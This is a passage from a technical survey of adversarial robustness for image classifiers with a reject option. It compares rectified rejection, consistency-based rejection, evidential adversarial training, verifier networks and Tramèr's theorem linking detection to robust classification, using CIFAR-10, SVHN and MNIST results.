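A threshold added after training can use only the information in the network's confidence scores. Two early methods instead train the rejector along with the classifier. CARL (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) learns a classifier and the region of inputs on which it should abstain. ATRO (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) learns when to refuse during adversarial training. Both use margin-based losses, which penalise a score unless it is on the right side of its cutoff by a set distance.

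Neither CARL nor ATRO did better than a plain threshold when Pang and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10. Under L∞ attacks of 8/255, CARL's rejection score had an AUC of 0.54 and ATRO's had 0.65. Pang and colleagues point out that both methods ignore the classifier's confidence, which already predicts errors fairly well.

Another design adds a "refuse" label to the classifier's list of classes. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter introduced this method in 2021 to obtain provable guarantees. Chen and colleagues tested a version that replaced the provable bounds in training with ordinary PGD. The resulting networks refused no clean images on MNIST or SVHN and only 2.1% on CIFAR-10. Their error with detection on CIFAR-10 was 53.3%, no better than that of standard adversarial training with no reject option. The training seems to have produced classifiers that hardly ever use the extra label.

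### Rectified rejection

Pang and colleagues start with true confidence, the probability that a network gives to the correct label. A deployed network can't compute this ideal score because the correct label is unknown. If a network gives a picture of a cat 60% "dog" and 30% "cat", its confidence is 60% but its true confidence is 30%. An adversarially trained network classified 53.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Refusing pictures with low confidence raised the accuracy on the accepted ones to 57.2%, and refusing those with low true confidence raised it to 88.8%. A score that approximated true confidence well could therefore make refusal much more effective.

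Their method, rectified rejection, tries to learn such a score. A small second network reads the classifier's features and outputs a correction A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is the ordinary confidence multiplied by this correction:

$$\text{R-Con}(x)=f_{\hat y}(x)\,A(x)\qquad\qquad A^*(x)=\frac{f_y(x)}{f_{\hat y}(x)}$$

Here ŷ is the label the network returns, y is the correct label, and A* is the correction that would make rectified confidence equal true confidence. A* is 1 when the returned label is correct, and 0.5 in the cat example. The training data includes the correct labels, so A can be trained on attacked pictures alongside the classifier. This adds only about 1% to the training time.

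Pang and colleagues prove that confidence and true confidence together separate right answers from wrong ones. When the network's confidence is above 50% and its answer is right, its true confidence is the same number, so it is also above 50%. If the answer is wrong, true confidence is below 50%, because the correct label can receive at most the remaining probability.

Rectified confidence has the same property if the correction is accurate enough. If A(x) is within ξ/2 of A*(x), for some ξ below 1, and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above 0.5 for right answers and below 0.5 for wrong ones. With ξ = 0.2, A may be off by up to 0.1 and the confidence must exceed 0.556. For a right answer, A is then at least 0.9, so the rectified confidence is above 0.556 × 0.9 = 0.5. For a wrong answer with confidence c, the rectified confidence is at most (1 − c) + 0.1c, which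 is below 0.5 when c is above 0.556.

The theorem assumes that A is accurate on the attacked picture, but an attacker can search for a picture on which it isn't. Pang and colleagues estimate how hard it is to learn an accurate A by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins. With ξ = 0.1, the network only has to place each input in the right one of 20 bins, and they expect this to work for 70% to 90% of CIFAR inputs. Under attack, however, choosing among the 20 bins may be no easier than choosing among the ten original labels. In their experiments, only about half of the attacked pictures met the theorem's conditions.

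The measured gains are small. The table shows accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images when each method may refuse at most 5% of the images it labels correctly. All the networks were trained on L∞ changes of 8/255, and the attacks were not designed to fool the rejector.

| Training and rejection score | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRO | 73.4% | 36.0% | 21.4% | 41.5% |
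| CARL | 85.5% | 51.7% | 30.4% | 66.0% |
| Standard, confidence | 86.5% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 69.1% |
| Standard, rectified | 86.9% | 58.2% | 35.3% | 70.2% |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 67.9% |
| TRADES, rectified | 86.5% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 69.0% |

Rectified rejection gains about a point over a confidence threshold, and no more on the unseen attacks than on the seen one.

Under AutoAttack, the same networks with rectified rejection had a much higher accuracy of 84.3% on accepted pictures, but this mostly reflects how AutoAttack works. AutoAttack changed more labels than a ten-step PGD attack did: accuracy before refusal was 48.6% under AutoAttack and 54.4% under PGD. However, it stops once a label changes, which leaves the wrong answer with low confidence, and it returns the clean picture when it fails. This makes wrong answers easy to tell from right ones. An attacker who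 aimed for an accepted wrong answer would do far better.

Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the rejector together. The average L∞ change needed to fool the network rose from 15/255 to 38.6/255 when the attack also had to pass the rejector. However, they counted an attack as successful only if its score exceeded the median score on the training set. A rejector with that cutoff would refuse about half the training images, so these distances overstate the protection at a practical threshold.

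Chen and colleagues re-tested rectified rejection with an attack that raises both a wrong label's probability and the learned correction. On CIFAR-10, rectified rejection's error with detection was 51.2% at the attack budget used in training and 88.7% at double that budget, compared with 50.0% and 89.5% for standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The two methods were also within two points of each other on SVHN. The learned correction seems to add nothing against an attacker who targets it.

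### Why distance to the boundary can help

Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), refuses a picture if a very small change to it would alter the network's label. Such pictures lie close to a decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the label changes.

Let f* be a network that always answers, and let ε be the attacker's budget. Build a second network that refuses any picture within a distance δε of a decision boundary of f* and otherwise returns the label from f*. Chen and colleagues prove that the error of this network satisfies

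$$R_\epsilon(f_\delta,\alpha)\le R_{\epsilon'}(f^*)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\;(1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The left side is the error at α on the robustness curve, which counts a refusal as an error if the attacker can force it within a fraction α of the budget. The right side is the ordinary robust error of f* at budget ε′.

The proof deals with the attacker's two goals separately. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker needs a misclassified picture with no decision boundary within δε. Moving that picture a fraction δ of the way back to the original covers a distance of at most δε, so it crosses no boundary and the label stays wrong. The new picture is within (1 − δ)ε of the original, so an attacker with only that smaller budget could have fooled f*.

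To force a refusal, the attacker needs a picture that is within αε of the original and within δε of another picture with a different label. At least one of these two pictures has a wrong label, and both are within (α + δ)ε of the original. The theorem is stated for two labels, but this argument works for any number.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which f* labels every clean picture correctly and every picture is at least 3ε/4 from a boundary. With a budget ε of 0.04, that distance is 0.03. An attacker can fool f* on every picture between 0.03 and 0.04 from a boundary, which could be most of them. If the network refuses anything within 0.01 of a boundary (δ = 1/4), an attacker who uses the whole budget gets at most 0.01 past the boundary, where the network refuses instead of answering wrongly. The attacker has to change a picture by at least 0.02, half the budget, even to force a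 refusal, and smaller changes do not affect the answer.

Refusing helps with pictures that an attacker could just barely push across a boundary, but not with those already close to one, so the gain depends on how many pictures are of the first kind. A larger δ blocks more wrong answers but lets the attacker force refusals with smaller changes. Chen and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable in the worst case, because for some data no classifier can do better than the bound.

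### Consistency-based rejection in practice

Nobody can compute the exact distance to a boundary in a large network, so CPR searches for a nearby change of label with PGD. For each input, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the network's label for the input.
2. Starting from the input itself, run a fixed number of PGD steps that raise the loss for that label, without changing any number by more than the consistency radius.
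3. Compute the label at the final point. If it differs from the first label, refuse. Otherwise, return the first label.

The search has no random start, so the same input always gets the same decision. It works with any trained network without retraining, and the defender uses clean pictures to set the radius, much as they would to set a confidence threshold. A larger radius leads to more refusals. Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 20 steps on MNIST, and the method refused about 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 0.0055 and ten steps, and it refused about 5%.

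The table shows the error with detection for the same networks with no reject option, a confidence threshold and CPR.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Standard: none | Confidence | CPR | TRADES: none | Confidence | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (seen) | 15.3% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (seen) | 54.9% | 53.9% | 44.2% | 48.0% | 47.1% | 38.0% |
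| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.3% | 88.2% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (seen) | 52.4% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 78.1% |

CPR has the lowest error in every row, although it faced more attacks than the other methods, including some designed to defeat it. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it lowers the error from 50.0% to 42.9% at the training budget and from 84.9% to 78.1% at double the budget. It does so without refusing more clean pictures, since both rules refuse about 9.6% of them. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

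The theorem helps explain the size of these gains. The radius of 0.0055 is about 1.4/255. If the search always found a nearby change of label, CPR would cut an attacker's effective budget from 8/255 to 6.6/255, which is useful but leaves most of the attack intact.

On MNIST, the radius is a much larger share of the budget. With a budget of 0.4 and a radius of 0.1, an attack succeeds only if a change of 0.3 or less already fools the underlying network, and 0.3 is the budget used in training. The improvement from 100% to 9.6% therefore comes from bringing the larger attack back within the range where adversarial training works. At budgets well above 0.4, this protection would probably disappear.

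The MNIST results also suggest that the search is imperfect. By the theorem, the error of TRADES with CPR at 0.4 should be no higher than that of TRADES alone at 0.3, but the measured errors were 13.3% and 10.7%, respectively. Either the 20-step search missed some nearby label changes, or AutoAttack missed some errors in the network without a reject option.

### What the extra refusals cost

Unlike CCAT, CPR does not tend to refuse pictures with tiny changes. On CIFAR-10, the error of TRADES with CPR stays at 42.9% even if refusing a picture changed by up to 20% of the budget counts as an error. Larger changes can lead to more refusals. If every refusal counts as an error, TRADES with CPR has an error of at least 54.1%, compared with 51.3% for TRADES alone.

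This drawback is small on CIFAR-10 but severe on MNIST, where the TRADES network had a 99.6% error at the training budget. The theorem explains this as well, because a change of 0.3 followed by a search of 0.1 covers a total distance of 0.4, at which an attacker can fool the network on every digit. The same search radius that stops wrong answers at a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker force refusals at 0.3. CPR therefore makes sense on MNIST only if somebody can deal with many refusals.

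CPR also makes every prediction slower. An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass through the network. With ten search steps, CPR needs ten forward and ten backward passes for the search, plus two forward passes to compute the labels.

### What CPR's tests say about other attack families

All of the "unseen attacks" in Chen and colleagues' paper, including its appendices, are L∞ attacks with a larger budget, so they don't show whether CPR helps against other types of attack.

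The theorem gives some reason for doubt because it holds only if the consistency search uses the same norm as the attacker, whichever norm that is. With an L∞ radius of 0.0055, the guarantee covers reversing at most 0.0055 of the attacker's change to each pixel value. If an attacker turns a black pixel white, the search is only guaranteed to include a version of the picture in which that pixel is 0.0055 darker. The same limit applies to the repainted pixels of a border or patch.

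CPR could do better than this guarantee, because the search can also change all the other pixel values in the picture. On a CIFAR-10 picture, those changes can have an L2 norm of up to 0.30. If an attacked picture's wrong label is fragile, the search might change it, whatever attack produced the picture. Testing this would require an attacker who knows about the search and pushes the picture further into the wrong class.

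### When more robust accuracy brings less useful confidence

Most reject options still depend on the network's probabilities, which adversarial training can change. Sournac and colleagues built their July 2026 benchmark to measure this effect. It compares six earlier training methods with a new one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two network designs and four kinds of data augmentation. They test each network on clean pictures, pictures attacked with AutoAttack, and pictures with common corruptions such as noise and blur.

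The table shows some CIFAR-10 results with basic augmentation, averaged over three training runs. EV-AT is the new method. The AUC measures how well the rejection score separates right answers from wrong ones under AutoAttack. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also makes small damaging changes to the network's weights during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUC | AUGRC (lower is better) |
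|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.975 | 12.3% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.930 | 12.8% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.939 | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.932 | 11.3% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.970 | 10.7% |

TRADES labels more attacked pictures correctly than standard adversarial training, but its confidence is a worse guide to which answers are wrong. This outweighs the gain in accuracy, so TRADES has a higher (worse) AUGRC. IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate than standard adversarial training, but its confidence is also a worse guide to its errors, which offsets part of the gain. With the AUC of standard adversarial training, its AUGRC would have been about 10.2% instead of 11.3%.

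### Training the evidence as well as the label

EV-AT, short for Evidential Adversarial Training, changes what the network outputs. Instead of logits, it produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each label. The method adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities:

$$a_k=e_k+1\qquad S=\sum_k a_k\qquad p_k=\frac{a_k}{S}$$

With ten labels and no evidence for any of them, each label gets a probability of 10%. If the network then finds 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the others, the probability of "cat" rises to 91%. The numbers $a_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. It narrows as the total S grows. The network refuses an input when the entropy of the class probabilities is too high, meaning they are spread over too many labels.

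The first part of the training loss rewards evidence for the correct label on clean images and penalises evidence for the others. The second part uses PGD to find the allowed change that most alters the logarithms of the $a_k$, then penalises the difference between the clean and attacked versions. Unlike the usual training attack, this one targets the amount of evidence as well as the label.

Sournac and colleagues show that if an attack changes none of these logarithms by more than ρ, it cannot change any class probability by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. For ρ = 0.1, that factor is 1.22, so a wrong label with a probability of 10% could not rise above 12.2%. But the result only applies where training has made the network this stable.

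EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5% over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked pictures. The best earlier method, TRADES with AWP, averaged 70.3% and 7.7%. EV-AT also uses AWP, which contributes much of the gain. In one set of experiments, removing AWP raised the average AUGRC from 6.7% to 8.2%, slightly worse than the 7.9% of standard adversarial training with the same augmentation. Replacing the evidence loss on clean pictures with the usual loss instead raised it to 7.9%.

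EV-AT's lead is also smaller under a different attack. With one augmentation, its AUGRC under AutoAttack was 10.4%, compared with 11.2% for TRADES with AWP. When Sournac and colleagues switched to PGD with 100 steps and used entropy as the rejection score for every method, the figures rose to 13.1% and 13.4%. AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label, which probably makes the rejection scores look better here, as it did for rectified rejection. Both of the benchmark's attacks are designed to change the label, not to lower the entropy of a wrong answer. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about differences between training methods than about how well any of the trained networks would refuse inputs under an adaptive attack.

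### A second network that checks the first

Every method so far loses clean accuracy because its classifier is adversarially trained. In their November 2026 paper, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep an ordinary classifier and adversarially train only a second network, the verifier, which checks the classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean accuracy is 93.0%, while the verifier's would be only 85.7% if it labeled the images itself.

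The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each training image, PGD searches for an L∞ change of at most 8/255 that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong label and the verifier misclassify the image. The verifier then learns to label the changed image correctly. Another loss term keeps the verifier's outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

The system refuses a picture if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. Each label has its own threshold, set so that the system refuses about 5% of the clean pictures given that label. An attacker therefore has to make the classifier, an ordinary network, choose a wrong label and make the verifier, an adversarially trained network, give that label enough probability to meet the threshold.

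Almost all of the verifier's resistance to attacks that target it comes from training on such attacks. In an experiment with one training run, these attacks got past the verifier 99.8% of the time without that training and 53.8% of the time with it. With the full method, they succeeded 57.2% of the time on average over three runs. Direct attacks on four simpler detectors, including a confidence threshold and a version of the Mahalanobis detector, succeeded at least 98% of the time.

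The paper's other main idea, activation signatures, did not improve detection. These are patterns that the training attack uses to push the classifier's internal activations toward those of real members of the target class. Without the signatures, 51.1% of attacks got past the verifier, compared with 57.2% with them. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

A gap in clean accuracy between the two networks makes the verifier easier to pass. On the clean CIFAR-10 pictures used to test the detector, the classifier was right and the verifier wrong at least 7.7% of the time. The system refuses only about 5.6% of clean pictures, so it must accept some labels that the verifier does not rank first. An attacker therefore does not always need to make the verifier rank the wrong label first.

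If attacks succeed on 57% of the 93% of pictures that the classifier labels correctly, they cause errors on about 53% of all pictures. Adding the 7% that it mislabels when clean gives an error of about 60%, before counting correct answers refused on clean pictures. As a rough comparison, standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold had an error of 50.0% in Chen and colleagues' tests at the same budget. The verifier's true error is probably higher than 60%, because its attackers could not choose the easiest wrong label. Compared with adversarial training, the verifier seems to preserve clean accuracy but make more errors under attack.

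### How much the L2 budget explains

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the verifier against L2 attacks, which it had not been trained on. The table shows how often attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. STL-10 is a set of 96×96-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ PGD, 8/255 (seen) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
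| L2, 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier is almost useless against the L2 attack, but on STL-10 it does better against the L2 attack than against the attack it was trained on. The L2 budget of 3.0 may explain much of the difference, because the same budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image.

On the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, an L∞ change of 8/255 is at most 1.74 in L2, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows every change in the L∞ test and many larger ones. A change of 3.0 spread evenly over an image would shift each pixel value by almost 14/255. The budget is also six times the 0.5 that Sournac and colleagues use for L2 on CIFAR-10. Even a verifier that worked equally well in both norms would therefore do worse in the L2 test.

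A full-sized STL-10 picture has 27,648 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 5.22. If the networks used full-sized pictures, the L2 attacker could change each number by less than 5/255 on average, so the verifier would have faced a weaker attack in L2 than in L∞, at least for changes spread over the whole picture. The system took about four times as long per picture on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the STL-10 pictures were larger than CIFAR-10's.

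The 96% on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects both a new norm and a much larger attack, and the 38% on STL-10 may reflect a smaller attack. Separating the effect of the norm from that of attack size would require L2 tests at several budgets on each dataset, starting well below 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

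## Checking a detection claim against the record of robust classifiers

The error measured for a defence depends on how strong the attacks were, as the re-test of CCAT showed. Most readers cannot repeat a paper's attacks, but they can compare its claim with what robust classifiers have achieved. Tramèr proved that a detector that works at some budget can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is just as robust at half that budget. A claim about detection therefore implies a claim about classification, and researchers know much better what is possible in classification.

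"Detector" here means any classifier that may refuse, whether it uses a confidence threshold or a separate test.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has an error with detection of β at budget ε. The new classifier handles an input in these steps:

1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
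3. If there is no such picture, guess.

This classifier has a robust error of at most β at budget ε/2. To see why, take a picture x on which the detector succeeds, meaning that it labels x correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every version within ε. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and gives the result, x̂, to the new classifier. There are three cases:

- The detector accepts x̂. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the label is correct.
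- The detector refuses x̂, and the search finds an accepted picture x′. It takes at most ε/2 to get from x to x̂ and at most ε/2 more to get to x′, so x′ is within ε of x. The detector accepts x′, so its label is correct.
- The search finds nothing. This cannot happen, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector succeeds. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's, because it returns the same answer whenever the detector returns one.

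The search makes this classifier useless in practice. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so the number of possible images can have over 2,900 digits.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something like 011 and knows that an error has occurred. If noise flips only one digit, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer codeword. In Tramèr's construction, clean pictures correspond to codewords, and the search is for a clean picture near the altered one.

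### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse. Any classifier with a robust error of β at ε/2 yields a detector that refuses an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. This detector has an error with detection of at most β at budget ε.

The proof uses the argument behind CPR, the consistency check of Chen and colleagues, with a search radius of half the attack budget ε. If the detector accepts a wrong label on some x̂ within ε of x, the point halfway between x̂ and x has the same wrong label because it lies within the search radius of x̂. The classifier is therefore wrong within ε/2 of x.

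The detector loses clean accuracy because it accepts a clean picture only if no change within ε/2 alters its label. Its clean accuracy is therefore no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy. The record CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255. The converse would turn it into a detector with 73.7% accuracy at 16/255. This detector would refuse about a fifth of the clean pictures that the network labels correctly, whereas most papers allow a refusal rate of 1% or 5%.

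CPR gains much less than the converse allows because a larger radius makes it refuse more clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues had to use a radius of about 1.4/255 instead of 4/255 to keep clean refusals near 5%.

### How to check a claim

Tramèr uses the theorem as a plausibility test:

1. Find the norm, the attack budget and the dataset of the claim.
2. Convert the claim to accuracy with detection. If the paper gives only separate rates, subtract the share of clean pictures refused, the share of attacks missed and the clean error from 100%.
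3. Halve the budget.
4. Find the best robust accuracy that any classifier has reached at the halved budget.
5. If the claim is higher, either the detector implies a breakthrough in classification or its attacks missed many errors.

The subtraction in step 2 can count the same picture twice, for example if the network mislabels it and the detector also refuses it, so the result is a lower bound on what the paper claims. An AUC alone isn't enough for this step because it doesn't fix a threshold.

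Miller and colleagues (2019), for instance, reported figures for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% accuracy with detection at an L2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, their detector yields a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that budget.

He ran the same test on 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results by each detector's first authors. The classifier in the table is a 2021 network adversarially trained without extra training images.

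| Detector | Budget | Accuracy with detection, at least | Half the budget | Best classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin, 2020 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
| Feinman, 2017 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| Miller, 2019 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| Raghuram, 2021 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| Roth, 2019 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
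| Lee, 2018 (Mahalanobis) | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| Li, 2019 | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% |

The size of the excess matters more than the count of 12. One ImageNet detector exceeded the record by only two points, 7% against 5%, which is too little to discredit it. The claim for Raghuram's detector was at least 74% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9, while the best classifier scored 0% at half that budget. This claim is doubtful even without a theorem, because the budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

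Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. The Mahalanobis detector's published results imply an error of at most 19% at a budget of 20/255, but with stronger attacks, Stutz and colleagues later measured a thresholded error of 94.1% at 0.03, less than half that budget.

Tramèr compares these papers to mathematical papers that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has warned about, whose methods would also prove a much stronger result that the authors never discuss.

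### The check applied to CCAT, CPR and a 2025 detector

None of the papers below makes the following comparisons, which combine their figures with the classifier records.

The L∞ record at 8/255 is 73.7%, but the check often needs a figure for 4/255. If the accuracy of the 2021 network in the table fell steadily from 79% at 4/255 to 59% at 10/255, it lost about 13 points between 4/255 and 8/255. A similar loss would put the current record network at about 87% at 4/255. For an L2 budget of 1.0, interpolating the same way between the 2021 network's 66% and 36% gives about 57%, though newer networks are probably better.

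| Claim on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy with detection | Half the budget | Best classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, L2 of 2, original attacks | at most 47.8% | 1.0 | about 57% |
| TRADES with CPR, L∞ of 8/255 | 57.1% | 4/255 | about 87% |
| TRADES with CPR, L∞ of 16/255 | 21.9% | 8/255 | 73.7% |
| Layer disagreement, ordinary PGD, 8/255 | at least 88.0% | 4/255 | about 87% |
| Layer disagreement, AutoAttack, 8/255 | at least 77.6% | 4/255 | about 87% |
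| Layer disagreement, adaptive PGD, 8/255 | at most 22% | 4/255 | about 87% |

CCAT's error with detection is at least its thresholded error of 52.2%, so its accuracy with detection is at most 47.8%. This is below the record, so CCAT passes the check. But the L∞ re-test shows that this accuracy is at most 27.7% for the retrained CCAT networks. The check did not reveal that the original claim was at least 20 points too high for those networks.

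CPR also passes the check easily, but the converse is more informative. Without a reject option, the TRADES network was 48.7% accurate at 8/255. A perfect search with a radius of 8/255 would turn it into a detector with the same accuracy at 16/255, more than twice what CPR reached. But that detector would fail on over half of clean pictures, whereas CPR refuses about a tenth of them. A defender who wants answers on clean pictures therefore cannot get most of the possible gain from refusing.

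The third detector, by Yun and colleagues, looks for disagreement between a network's layers. At a 5% false positive rate, it missed only 0.7% of ordinary PGD attacks, and the system correctly labelled and accepted 88.7% of clean pictures, so its accuracy with detection was at least 88.0%. In 2021 that would have been nine points above the record at half the budget, which is a clear warning. Today it is about level with the estimated record. The AutoAttack result is below both records, but under Yun and colleagues' own adaptive attack, accuracy with detection falls to 22% or less.

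A detection claim far above the record of robust classifiers is probably wrong, but a claim below it may be wrong too, so the check cannot confirm a claim. As classifiers improve, the record rises and the check catches fewer exaggerated claims.

Yun and colleagues report much better results when they put their detector on an adversarially trained classifier. The adaptive attack then succeeded on fewer than 7% of the pictures the classifier had labelled correctly. If that classifier's clean accuracy is about 85%, which is typical of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the accuracy with detection is between 74% and 80%, which no record contradicts.

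The result would still be remarkable for a network with only 1.7 million weights. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.5% at 8/255, which perhaps corresponds to 72% at 4/255. The smaller network's result is worth testing with an attack that uses many restarts before anyone relies on it.

### Detectors with guarantees

The figures for certified defences are proven bounds that do not depend on an attack, and they fit the theorem closely. The certified detector that Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter introduced in 2021 has a proven accuracy with detection of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr compares it with a certified classifier from 2020 that has a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255. When both budgets are doubled, the detector's figure is 32% at 16/255 and the classifier's is 33% at 8/255.

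He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this match. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust network by checking every allowed change to the input, so it would not be surprising if a slow classifier beat the certified record.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive a guarantee for detection from a limit on how fast a network's output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by some L2 distance never changes the list of outputs by more than L times that distance. Let the margin q be the gap between the highest output and the second highest. If an attack δ turns the clean picture x into x̂ with a different label, then

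$$q(x)+q(\hat x)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The reason is that the old label's output exceeds the new label's by at least q(x) before the attack and falls below it by at least q(x̂) afterwards. The difference between the two outputs must therefore change by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and it can change by at most √2 L times the size of the attack.

Since q(x) is never negative, a successful attack within budget ε has a margin of at most √2 Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin at or below this bound catches all such attacks, however the attacker found them.

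The drawback is again that the rule refuses clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a type of network whose design guarantees L = 1. On CIFAR-10, the rule refused 10.5% of clean pictures at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0.

They report a lower refusal rate for their rule than for an older one, which refuses any input whose certified radius is smaller than the budget. But the two rules are the same by the formulas in their paper, so the difference probably comes from how they computed the radius.

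A defender who measures performance by the error with detection can halve the threshold, which is the same factor of two as Tramèr's. If a clean picture and its successfully attacked version both had margins above √2 Lε/2, the sum of the margins would violate the inequality. The detector therefore refuses every successful attack on a picture that it accepts when clean, and pictures that it refuses when clean already count as errors. At a budget of 1.0, halving the threshold would reduce clean refusals from 95.0% to 58.5%, the rate for the original rule at 0.5.

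For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a useful value of L. Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each input z by running PGD within the budget to find a nearby point z′ at which the network's label for z has lost as much support as possible. Writing q(z′) for the margin of that same label at z′, which is negative if another label has overtaken it, their simpler detector uses

$$L'=\frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt2\,\epsilon}\qquad\text{and refuses if}\qquad q(z)+q(z')\le\sqrt2\,L'\epsilon$$

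Substituting the first expression into the second cancels the estimate of L and leaves only q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector refuses an input exactly when its own search changes the label. This is the same rule as CPR's, with an L2 radius equal to the whole attack budget.

This explains the results on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The detector caught every attack in the tests, but it refused 15.3% of clean pictures at a budget of 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. An attacker could change the label on similar shares of pictures within the same budgets (11.4%, 26.1% and 98.5%). After L2 adversarial training, clean refusals at 0.5 fell to 29.8%, and the detector still caught 98.4% of PGD attacks. The detector needs to be built on a robust classifier, as the converse suggests.

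An L∞ version on the ordinary network refused 90.5% of clean pictures at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

The paper also calls many of these detections certified, including 76.4% of those at a budget of 0.1. The condition for certification compares L′ with a quantity that depends on the clean picture, which the defender does not have, so the defender can't tell whether the certificate covers a particular input. The certified share also depends on the attack. It fell to 9.0% when Zhang and colleagues switched to an attack that maximises the wrong label's margin, although the detector still caught every attack. A more thorough search for L′ raised the share to 98.0%.

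### Does it matter that the classifier is slow?

The theorem would be a poor guide to judging detection claims if slow classifiers could easily be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr argues that too little data is more likely to limit robustness than too little computation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still fail on new ones, and the slow classifier's search uses no additional training data.

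Larger networks hold the current records, which suggests that more computation also helps. But that computation went into training, whereas Tramèr's construction adds computation to a trained detector only when it classifies an image.

There are also artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no fast algorithm can learn one. The theorem does not rule out a fast detector for these tasks.

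### How much a factor of two is worth

The title of Tramèr's paper describes detection as "nearly" as hard as classification, but a factor of two in the budget can make a large difference. The 2021 network in the table had 66% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.85 and, by interpolation, about 21% at 1.7. The converse turns this network into a detector with 66% accuracy at 1.7. The option to refuse could therefore triple the accuracy for a defender who faces attacks of that size and can tolerate refusing many clean inputs.

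The gain is smaller where accuracy falls slowly as the budget grows. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the same network had about 66% accuracy, and the ideal detector would have 79%.

### What the theorem leaves open about training data

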